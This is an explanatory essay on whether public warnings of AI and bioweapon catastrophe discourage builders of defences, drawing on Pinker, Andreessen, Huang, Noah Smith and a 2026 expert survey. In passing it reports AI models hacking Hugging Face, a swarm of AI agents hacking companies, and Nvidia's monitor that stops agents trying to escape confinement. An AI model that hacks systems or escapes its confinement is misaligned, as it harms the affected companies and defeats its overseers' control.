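# Do warnings of catastrophe discourage builders and so increase risk?

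## The claim and the three steps it depends on

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or more, up to human extinction. Scientists, engineers and executives have warned of it in connection with several technologies, and by 2026 much of the public argument was about artificial intelligence (AI) and the deliberate alteration of viruses and bacteria, two fields that overlap. People disagree about how large the danger is, and also about how the warnings affect those who hear them. The warnings may lead people to prepare, but some technologists think they are more likely to discourage people, and that this makes a catastrophe more probable.

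The claim is that when public discussion dwells on how a technology might kill everyone, people who would have built things lose confidence or become ashamed of the work, and so build less. The things they don't build would include vaccines, detectors and safer AI systems, leaving the world more exposed to the disasters people were warning about. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a short version when he said that pessimists were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", as TechSpot quoted him.

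A builder here means anyone who puts work or money into making a technology, such as a founder, engineer, scientist or investor. The claim about builders has three steps.

1. Attention to catastrophe lowers builders' morale or confidence.
2. Builders with lower morale build less.
3. Less building means more risk.

Each step can be false while the other two are true. Step one fails if people get used to warnings or take them as a reason to work harder. Step two fails if frightened people go on building anyway, and there is some sign of that inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who make the technology sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030 (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, they kept building despite the same fear that made him stop. Step three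 fails if the thing that nobody built was itself the danger.

A little notation shows how the steps combine. Let W be the amount of warning, M the morale of builders, B the amount they build and R the risk. Then, for small changes,

effect of W on R = (change in M per unit of W) × (change in B per unit of M) × (change in R per unit of B).

In the claim, these three factors are negative, positive and negative, so their product is positive and more warning means more risk. If any factor is zero, the effect disappears. If one sign is reversed, warnings reduce risk. If two are reversed, the product is positive again, but for a reason unrelated to discouragement. For example, if warnings excited builders and what they built was dangerous, warnings would increase risk by raising morale.

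### Capability builders and defence builders

The notation is too crude because it treats all building as one quantity, while the answer at more than one step can differ between capability building and defence building. Capability building is work that makes a technology more powerful, however it is used. Defence building is work on things that prevent, detect or limit a catastrophe, such as vaccines, air cleaning, pathogen detection and AI safety research.

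Step three depends on which kind of building the warnings discourage. Less defence building almost always means less protection, but less capability building might increase risk, if the capability would have gone into cures and detectors, or reduce it, if the capability would have gone to an attacker.

Step one is less obvious. Demoralisation is the loss of the will to work on something because the effort seems futile or shameful, and the two kinds of builder are vulnerable for different reasons. An engineer who makes AI models more powerful and hears that they may kill millions has a reason to feel ashamed. Someone who designs air filters has no such reason, but she could stop if her work seems futile because she thinks the attack will come before the filters are ready or that no filter would be enough. The same warning might also bring her customers and a budget.

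Whether warnings raise or lower risk can depend on which builders they discourage. In an invented example, each 1% cut in defence work raises risk by 0.3%, and each 1% cut in capability work lowers it by 0.1%. If warnings cut both kinds of work by 10%, risk rises by 2%. If they cut capability work by 10% but defence work by only 2%, risk falls by 0.4%, even though the technology is the same.

The labels apply to pieces of work, so one laboratory may do both kinds. For example, the United Kingdom set up the AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026. Its stated purposes are to speed up the discovery of medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government put in £100 million and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million.

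### Demoralisation, prohibition and obstruction

Warnings can reduce building in two ways that don't involve morale, so a fall in building after a wave of warnings does not show that anyone was discouraged.

One way a warning can stop work is by leading officials to forbid it. In 2026 the United States adopted a policy against high-risk research in the life sciences. Wain-Hobson's *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* says the policy forbids researchers to turn AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. Scientists under that policy may still want to do the work as much as before.

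Obstruction is the other. The work stays legal, but safeguards make it slower, dearer or clumsier. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, proposed that AI developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of the data on which they train their models. He conceded, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that this would make the models less useful for certain research, and thought the price worth paying. Some academics fear that price. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes one who worries that AI companies can judge a line of research dangerous and "then they can just shut it down". (Wain-Hobson has no patience with the complaint.)

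One way to tell prohibition, obstruction and demoralisation apart is to ask what would bring the work back. Repealing a rule ends a prohibition. A better-designed safeguard, or an exemption for researchers whose identity the company has checked, ends an obstruction. Demoralised builders already have permission, tools and perhaps money but still do not build, and only in their case would quieter warnings be the direct remedy. The distinction also helps us avoid attributing every budget cut to discouragement. For example, Transformer reports that in 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the US Department of Health and Human Services, a heavy loss of defence capacity that can be explained without low morale.

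### Four positions

People in this dispute disagree over which steps hold. Those who say that warnings discourage builders accept all three. Others, including the economist and blogger Noah Smith, hold that warnings lead people to build defences, which reverses step one for the builders who matter most. A third camp says that warnings help sell AI because fear makes a product look powerful, and Gizmodo has "zero doubt" that companies use the tactic. A fourth camp says that warnings should slow AI down, and so counts less capability building as a benefit. The Greek news site Enikos reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026.

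A person can hold more than one of these views. Huang, for example, has argued both that fear drives investors away and that the cybersecurity industry stirs up fear to create demand.

### Why bioweapons are the standard example

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, and almost all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop. Axios called the scenario plausible, but not likely. Bioweapons have also become the usual test case for the claim that warnings discourage builders and so increase risk, because of how attack and defence are related in biology.

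The same biological knowledge can help people or harm them. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI risk, credits synthetic biology with Covid vaccines that reached patients ten times faster than any earlier vaccine, but also says the field opened new routes to weapons of mass destruction. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* describes a team that used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria, in the hope of treating infected patients. The project also raised fears, because some viruses harm people. The team foresaw the danger and restricted its models' training data, which makes this one case of builders who took a warning seriously and kept building. The case also shows why general warnings about biology cannot discourage only the dangerous work.

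Speed is another reason. An infection that people pass on before they feel ill could reach most of a population before doctors recognise it. In the scenario in Smith's *Here's how we're all going to die*, researchers design good vaccines overnight, but still too late. Smith and Naam (2026) contrast the body with software in *AI biosecurity*. Engineers can find and fix the flaws in a program, but nobody understands the human body well enough, or can alter it freely enough, to do the same. Much of the defence therefore has to come from outside the body, through clean air, early detection and checks on who can order dangerous material.

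Those defences take years to build, and an attacker chooses when to strike. Smith and Naam infer that planners should prepare for what AI will be able to do by the time a society-wide defence is ready, rather than for what it can do now. A delayed consumer product loses its maker some sales, but a missing detector does no harm until an attack, when it is too late to build one. If warnings do drive builders away, they would do the most harm in defence.

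Warnings can also help builders by creating demand for defences. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Few customers of a company that sells protection against such attacks have seen one, so demand depends on their believing the threat is real, and that belief comes largely from warnings. Without warnings, companies that build defences might be less discouraged but lack funds.

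### How seriously experts took the risk in 2026

Axios based its July 2026 column on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI specialists from 37 countries published in June. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's numbers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. 214 participants completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants who claimed expertise in it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

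On average they gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. For "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, accident or aims of their own, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%. When all participants picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

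These numbers are high, but they cover more than bioweapons. The weapons category also includes malicious software and autonomous weapons, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. Axios presented the two 12% figures as one chance and "another", but adding them could count the same event twice, because Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could belong in either category. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths.

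The drop from 21% to 12% is a rough guide to how much these specialists thought protective effort could achieve, and so to what is at stake if the people who would make that effort are discouraged. It is rough because mitigation included regulation as well as building, and because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. One of them, Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the findings "a call to arms for those building and governing AI" in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). He evidently expects alarm to motivate builders, which is the opposite of step one.

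Many biologists think people overstate the danger, though the evidence that they think so comes from interviews and essays, not a poll. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes with relief a reply to Smith by Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer and evaluates AI systems for protein design. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged the effect of present chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos's summary of a New York Times analysis. Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that laboratory practitioners consider bioweapons hard to make and also poor weapons, since nobody can aim or time them, and think people who want to do harm mostly have easier means.

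One experiment supports the doubters. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A later analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models had often given wrong advice. The result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the models' advice can improve. Experts have underestimated the pace of improvement before. Smith and Naam cite a forecasting study in which the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting in 2030, although models had already done so by April 2025.

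Whether a warning is accurate is a separate question from whether it discourages builders, because a true warning can demoralise people and an exaggerated one can attract recruits. Exaggeration can also do damage by pointing builders at the wrong problem. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who argue that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". If they are right, a warning can leave a gap in defences even if it discourages no one.

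## The case that talk of catastrophe discourages builders

Those who think talk of catastrophe discourages builders argue that a warning can harm the people who hear it. Some point to citizens who give up, others to engineers who grow up without a future they want to build, or to investors who withhold their money. They say these effects are missing from the common assumption that a warning can do little harm because people prepare if the danger is real and only waste some precautions if it isn't.

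### Fatalism

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker describes three harms of dwelling on doom. First, a false alarm can itself cause a catastrophe. American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. Second, people have limited money, brainpower and anxiety, and they tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, so a science-fiction plot can take attention from climate change or nuclear war. The third harm, which he considers the greatest, is fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does can change the outcome. He suggests that people who think humanity is finished anyway have no reason to give up the convenience of fossil fuels.

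Of the three harms, only fatalism involves discouragement. In the missile-gap case, warnings did increase risk, but by frightening governments into building more weapons, as in the earlier example of warnings that excite builders of dangerous things. If people have a fixed supply of anxiety, warnings change what they work on, but not necessarily how much they do. Quieter warnings might help with all three harms. Better intelligence would also have exposed the missile gap as false, and a ranking of threats would help people who worry about too many things at once, but neither would do much for someone who has despaired.

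A frightening estimate of the danger is not enough to produce fatalism, which also depends on what people come to believe about the remedy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks the chance of a disaster is 10% and that a project she could join would remove a fifth of that risk. The project would then lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. If a warning persuades her that the chance is really 30%, and she still believes the project would remove a fifth of it, the reduction is 6 points and she has more reason to join. But if the warning also persuades her that the project would remove less than a fifteenth of the risk, the reduction is less than the original 2 points and she has less reason to join.

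Pinker cites polls as evidence that many people expect catastrophe. He reports that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they get older, as do 15% of people worldwide and between a quarter and a third of Americans. He also cites a 2013 survey in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people must look after their own. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook calls this mood "collapse anxiety" and thinks it is a major reason why Americans are not happier as their lives improve.

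These polls are evidence for the first step, that attention to catastrophe lowers morale, though they don't show that warnings caused the gloom. For the second step, that people with lower morale build less, the essay's evidence is the survey answers and a rhetorical question. Both concern sacrifices by citizens, such as burning less fuel. Pinker assumes that a vaccine designer would react the same way.

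He does argue for step three, that less building means more risk. Engineers could track asteroids and nudge them off course. NASA has worked out a way to pump water into a supervolcano and draw off heat until the magma is too cool to erupt. Earlier generations had no defence against either, so in that respect technology has made the present era unusually safe. The argument is good for asteroids and volcanoes but weaker for an engineered virus, because its designer can learn from our research.

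### Pinker on bioterrorism

Pinker treats bioterrorism mainly as a possible false alarm, and his list of newly fashionable menaces includes teenagers who brew "a genocidal virus." He also argues that this fear has already made the world less safe, because the great powers won't promise never to use nuclear weapons first, partly to keep the option of using them against bioterror and cyberattacks.

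Pinker estimates the danger as a chain of fractions. He starts with the people who want to commit mass murder, then takes the share of them who could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, the share of those whose schemes succeed, and the share of successes that end civilisation. Suppose, for example, that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wants to commit mass murder, which gives 8,000 people. If one in a thousand of them could make such a weapon, 8 remain. If one attempt in ten succeeds and one success in a hundred ends civilisation, the expected number of civilisation-ending attacks is 0.008.

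The final figure is small because it is a product of small fractions, but it is proportional to each of them. If AI models made ten times as many of those 8,000 people competent, the figure would rise tenfold. Much of the argument among biologists over whether chatbots help novices concerns this fraction. According to the chapter, nobody could tune a germ for a pandemic without experiments on living people, which even terrorists would be unlikely to carry out. The calculation covers only people who mean harm, so it leaves out laboratory accidents.

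Pinker bet against a prediction that did include accidents. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Hour* is one of the essay's main targets, bet him that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. According to UnHerd, the stake was $400, and the winner depends on whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to humans from a bat cave. The deadline passed without a result, and in June 2021 Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, was still discussing whether to name a winner. A win for Rees would show that one warning was sound, but not whether warnings of that kind make people give up.

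### Torres's objections and Pinker's reply

The philosopher Émile Torres (2019) wrote to several people Pinker had quoted or cited, and reports in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* that they objected to how he had represented them. Pinker illustrates fatalism with a line from the *New York Times* about grim facts that should lead anyone to conclude "that humanity is screwed". Its writer, Kai Bird, was reviewing a book about nuclear weapons, and told Torres he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable. Pinker also names the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who publicly doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Russell, who is one of the best-known people to warn of that risk, called the description incorrect.

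Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. The quotations were "apt sayings", he wrote, and he had never claimed that their authors agreed with him. Bird's words were there to introduce the subject of fatalism. As for Russell, the article in question also gives five ways of managing the risk, which Pinker takes as reasons to think the fear was misplaced from the start. He added that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. (The AI-risk specialists in the Delphi survey described earlier certainly did not.)

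Pinker's defence is fair for Bird, because a writer may borrow a phrase. But if the line is only an apt saying, it is not evidence that people who study catastrophe conclude that effort is useless, and the case for fatalism has to rest on the polls. The defence does not work for Russell, because a list of sceptics is a claim about what people believe. The statistician Olle Haggstrom sided with Torres in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), although he admired Pinker's earlier books.

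A third quotation in the dispute weakens step one more than either side noticed. Pinker quotes the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", which is that people who believe they live in the Last Days feel that their actions have historical meaning. Zencey complained to Torres that Pinker had used the sentence out of context, and Pinker maintained that he had used it accurately. Even on Pinker's reading, people who feel that their actions have historical meaning have a motive to work, which is the opposite of demoralisation.

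Torres makes a similar point in a longer critique, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres could find no data behind "collapse anxiety", and says that fear for the future was the main thing that drew them into the field. The report behind the poll of Australian children also found that 44% worried about the future impact of climate change, which Torres reads as a sign that young people take a real danger seriously.

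Even so, Torres concedes in the critique that talk of doom can discourage people. Torres endorses the idea of an "anthropocebo effect", a pessimism that leads people to accept destruction as inevitable, and reports a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that scholars neglect existential risk partly because the subject is depressing. If Bostrom is right, gloom has kept away some people who would have worked on defence. Torres and Pinker therefore agree that fatalism exists and is harmful. They disagree about how often warnings produce it, and neither has a measurement.

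Pinker and Torres also disagree about the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because programs stored years as two digits. Pinker calls it a false alarm on which the world spent $100 billion, and notes that many countries that did nothing had no trouble. Torres replies that some of the concerns were legitimate and that the work later helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Whoever is right, the warnings in Pinker's example did not discourage programmers, who carried out one of the largest repair jobs in the history of computing.

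### Culture

The argument's most quoted phrase comes from "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, in which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that society has been subjected to "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades". 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reproduces his list of the campaign's names, which include "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, the precautionary principle and risk management. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the two discuss the argument.

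Andreessen's argument is for step three. He says AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so anyone who slows it down lets people die, which is why 404 Media's title uses the word "murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this a powerful argument but said he should have stopped there, before the list of enemies. Car crashes kill a great many people, but not millions in one event, so the argument bears on catastrophic risk mainly through pandemics. For pandemics, the question is whether AI will help the people who make vaccines more than the people who make weapons.

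In his phrase about demoralisation, Andreessen asserts that warnings discourage builders but doesn't show it, and he leaves out the second step, that discouragement increases risk, because it seems to follow. Talk of existential risk cannot account for most of the six decades from 1963 to 2023, since the term dates from 2002, according to Torres. Andreessen also counts prohibition and obstruction as part of the same campaign as demoralisation, though they work by different means. A company's risk managers can stop a project without discouraging anyone, and a regulator who applies the precautionary principle can forbid one.

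In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the manifesto as a fellow optimist. He has founded two AI companies and worked on AI since childhood. He argued that optimism means working on the risks to bring about the good outcome, and that Andreessen had cast the people who do this as the enemy. This is a serious objection on the manifesto's own terms, because if shame demoralises builders, a famous investor who lists "trust and safety" among the enemies may demoralise the engineers who build safeguards.

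In *Innovation Starvation* (2011), the novelist Neal Stephenson explains how a culture might lose the will to build. He watched the last Space Shuttle lift off that summer and concluded that the United States could no longer "execute on the big stuff". At a conference he heard two theories of how science fiction could help. The first was that it inspires people to become scientists and engineers. The second was that a good story supplies a "hieroglyph", his term for a simple picture of an invention that everyone in a field recognises, such as Isaac Asimov's robots or Robert Heinlein's rocket ships.

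The hieroglyph theory is the more interesting because it concerns coordination. A large laboratory may employ thousands of people, each working on a small part of a problem. Managers can direct them through endless emails and slides, or the specialists can work towards a goal they all understand and largely coordinate themselves. Stephenson says science fiction has become darker and more sceptical since the 1950s, and so it supplies fewer such goals. If he is right, dark stories can reduce building even when every engineer is cheerful, because they no longer share a picture of what they are making. Biodefence seems to badly need such a picture, since few people could describe a city whose indoor air does not spread disease, though many can imagine a plague.

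Stephenson argues for steps one and two and describes a mechanism for them, whereas Andreessen offers only a phrase. For step three he mostly asserts that new technology is the only way out of humanity's predicaments, and he cites the ageing reactors at Fukushima as an example of what happens without it. But he blames warnings of catastrophe much less than a summary of his essay might suggest. He says writers turned to the destructive side effects of technology because they believed society already had all the technology it would ever need, which is complacency more than fear. He mainly blames modern managers' belief in certainty. In his account, a firm drops an idea once a quick web search shows that someone has tried it before, and managers who take a known risk can expect lawsuits from shareholders.

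In Stephenson's own history, fear also spurred invention. The great inventions of the mid-20th century came from people who had lived through the Depression, world war and the Cold War. Rivalry with the communist powers pushed American engineers to their limits, and a NASA veteran told Stephenson that the Moon landings were communism's greatest achievement.

The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest case for step three. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that safety comes from solving problems quickly. Pinker quotes him on people who died of exposure before anyone knew how to make fire, sometimes on top of the materials that would have saved them. Deutsch writes that the weather killed them in a narrow sense, but "the deeper explanation is lack of knowledge". The same holds for civilisations destroyed by plague or conquest, which better medicine or weapons would have saved. A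 society that stops learning is therefore unsafe, because it will eventually meet a danger it does not know how to handle.

Deutsch explains why it would be a disaster if warnings stopped people from solving problems, but showing that they do requires separate evidence. His example also involves a threat that can't learn. Cold weather can't learn from the discovery of fire, but a person who wants to start a pandemic can read a vaccine designer's published paper. When attackers can learn too, faster progress protects people only if defenders can use new knowledge sooner, or to greater effect, than attackers can.

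### Capital

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the warnings discourage investment. His remark about scared investors, quoted at the start, comes from the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026. He complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", and that 90% of the messaging was about pessimism and the end of the world. He was talking about investments that would make AI more functional, productive and useful, as well as safer.

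Huang asserts steps one and two together when he says that fear keeps money away. He assumes step three. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* pointed out that he did not explain how more money for AI infrastructure would make anyone safer. He also expects the money to buy three things besides safety, and those are mostly capability building.

Huang could have made a stronger case by focusing on funding for safety research. The companies that make AI more powerful also employ many of the people who study its dangers, and both kinds of work depend on the same investors and computers. If fear makes money scarce, managers may cut safety research first because it brings in the least revenue. Frightening investors could then make the public less safe. This argument would also need evidence that extra money goes to safety teams and not just to larger models.

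In the same interview he questioned the motives of AI executives who ask governments for rules, and suggested that the rules would "suffocate startups". Nvidia already had a quarrel with Anthropic, one of the companies that ask for rules. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* recalls that in May 2025 Huang clashed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei over the company's support for tighter limits on the export of advanced AI technology to countries such as China.

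As warnings grew louder in 2026, Huang said less about frightened investors and more about whether the warnings were true and why people gave them. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, adds that he told policymakers not to let "science fiction" guide them, since the United States could hurt itself by becoming too fearful. At a G20 meeting in early September he said that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced.

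His comparison with cars comes closest to an argument for step three. It applies to harms that are small enough to learn from. Engineers improved cars by studying crashes over decades, but a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity would not leave a series of similar cases to study.

In the second week of September Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up alarm because it was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in January, because if fear makes customers rush to buy security products, it also pays for building defences. Both claims can be true, for example if fear scares off investors in AI models while it attracts buyers of protection, but then warnings could either improve or reduce safety.

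He was bluntest in a CBS interview on 20 September, when he said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were irresponsible to frighten people. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he nevertheless called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to put engineers to work on safety and verification. He also suspected that the companies really wanted relief from existing laws, although he said he did not know their motives. He was more cautious about speed than his reputation suggests, saying the industry should go as fast as it could, "but not faster than we should".

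On 28 September Nvidia itself launched a safety product, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Hong describes its two parts. OpenShell confines AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agents from separate Nvidia processors and can stop one within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice-president said the system could have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though that is the seller's own claim. In the press release, Huang said society would get the benefits of AI only "if we solve AI safety".

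The launch gives his January argument some support, because Nvidia had used money from selling AI chips to fund a safeguard that runs on its own hardware. But it came at the height of the alarm, less than three weeks after he had accused another industry of creating a problem to sell the cure. The September warnings cannot have caused the work, which Nvidia must have begun earlier, but they did not deter the company from launching it.

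### What Huang's financial interest changes

Nvidia sells more chips and earns more when nobody slows AI companies down. Gizmodo suggested that Huang's real aim was to pad his profits. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but also seemed to be a genuine optimist. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged people's fears and answered them one by one. Hong notes that a rush to guard against rogue agents would sell chips too, so Huang has some financial interest on both sides.

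Huang's interest matters when listeners rely on his word. He meets investors all the time and may well know that some have lost their nerve, but he would have reason to say so even if they hadn't. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that warnings scare off investment. A neutral witness might say they do 60% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so hearing it from that witness should raise the listener's estimate to 75%. A witness who profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it is true and 75% if it is false, so hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to about 38%. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any witness with an interest, even a sincere one, because people easily come to believe claims they profit from.

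The strength of Huang's argument does not depend on who makes it. He claims that warnings reduce investment and that investment makes AI safer, and anyone can test both claims against financial records and the record of safety work without taking his word for them.

Huang said in January that AI chief executives who call for regulation are "advocating for themselves", as Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes him, and by September he was sure that they had ulterior reasons. They may, and that would be a reason to give their word less weight, as with his own, and to look harder at their evidence. Jacob Coxon is a better witness than either side's executives to what people inside Anthropic believe, because he gave up his job there, though he could still be wrong about 2030.

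## The case that warnings lead people to build defences

People who think warnings make the world safer argue that the first step of the discouragement claim is backwards for anyone who builds defences. In their view, warnings encourage these builders, because news of a threat brings customers and colleagues. Jensen Huang described much the same mechanism when he accused the cybersecurity industry of creating a problem in order to create demand. He meant that the industry was dishonest, but supporters of warnings approve of the mechanism if the problem is real.

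### Who would pay for protection

People don't build defences against a threat they have never heard of. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) opens with a warning given to American officials in 2023. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into the government building next to the White House. They held ingredients for something that could cause a pandemic, and he told the officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. RAND says policymakers have since taken note, and cites defensive measures in America's AI Action Plan and the priority that Britain gave chemical and biological defence in its 2025 defence review. These steps came after the warning, which fits the theory, but Covid had also given both governments a reason to think about pandemics.

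Even people who believe a warning may not pay for protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of detectors costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves $1 billion a year, 20 times its cost. But a large company that would bear 1% of the damage saves only $10 million, so neither it nor any company in the same position will buy the network. The seller can't charge everyone who benefits, because ending an outbreak early also protects people who paid nothing. Pandemics are also rare, so investors may wait decades for one that proves the product's worth.

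A government can count the whole $1 billion, so warnings should do most good when they reach people who spend public money. In *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Coller wants Congress to fund a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the programme under which the US government bought vaccine factories' capacity in 2020 before anyone knew which vaccine would work. He concedes that a permanent programme might sit unused for decades, which few investors would accept, and thinks only a statute could keep it alive through several administrations. He calls this a "hair-on-fire moment", and it's hard to see how he could ask for so much money without some alarm.

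### Smith's warning

Noah Smith has become the best-known advocate of this position. In August 2026, on his blog Noahpinion, he gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction". He said the figures were off the top of his head, and he gave no date for them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. The blog series *Exaggerating the risks* calls Ord's estimate very high and argues that he does not support it well enough. Smith's 10% is three times Ord's figure, though Smith may be counting collapses from which humanity would recover.

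Smith came to this view late, having argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race. He explained in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had failed to foresee AI that writes and runs software by itself, and he admitted that one post was especially gloomy partly because of a sick rabbit. He still says he is fairly calm about most risks from AI. All this makes him more credible than someone who predicts doom from every invention, but his view is still a guess rather than an estimate.

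He complains that relatively few people work on the threat. Commentators write about jobs, he says, prominent safety advocates try to stop superintelligence from existing, and many biologists look for reasons not to worry. He adds in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed.

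Smith doesn't say how many people work on each risk. He also says that biological risk doesn't stand out in surveys of experts, which is only partly right. More participants in the Delphi survey described earlier chose weapons and cyberattacks than any other risk, and nearly all the AI leaders who spoke privately to Axios named a pathogen. Many influential people were evidently worried already. If few of them were building defences, that is a problem for Smith's view that "we're not freaking out nearly enough", because it suggests that worry alone doesn't lead people to build defences.

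Jacob Coxon's resignation raises a similar difficulty. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, and in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith asks why this one reached the whole country. One of his guesses is that a swarm of AI agents had just hacked several companies. If he is right, people needed an event as well as a warning. Politicians afterwards proposed mostly restrictions, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders with 20-year prison sentences for work on superintelligence. None of the responses Smith lists would build defences such as detectors in airports.

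Smith supplied his own list of things to do in December, again on Noahpinion. He wants a layered defence, so that an attacker who gets past one obstacle meets another:

- control of laboratory machines that can make advanced DNA
- AI monitoring of all biology laboratories and of the orders they receive
- early warning of pathogens in air and water
- measures that don't depend on drugs, such as sterilising indoor air
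- research on hardening the human body against threats that have never existed in nature
- teams ready to develop and distribute vaccines and antivirals at speed

Smith wants layers because he expects many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Smith imagines that better simulations raise p from 0.000001% to 0.1%. Over 1,000 attempts (a number chosen here for illustration), the chance of at least one success would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 63%. Nobody has measured these percentages, but they illustrate why Smith takes little comfort from the fact that most designs fail.

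The effects of defensive layers multiply in the same way, to the defender's benefit. Six independent layers that each halved the expected harm would leave one sixty-fourth of it. But real layers can fail together, for instance if the same AI system screens both the laboratories and their orders and misses the same threat in both. Smith says he has no idea whether his list would be enough.

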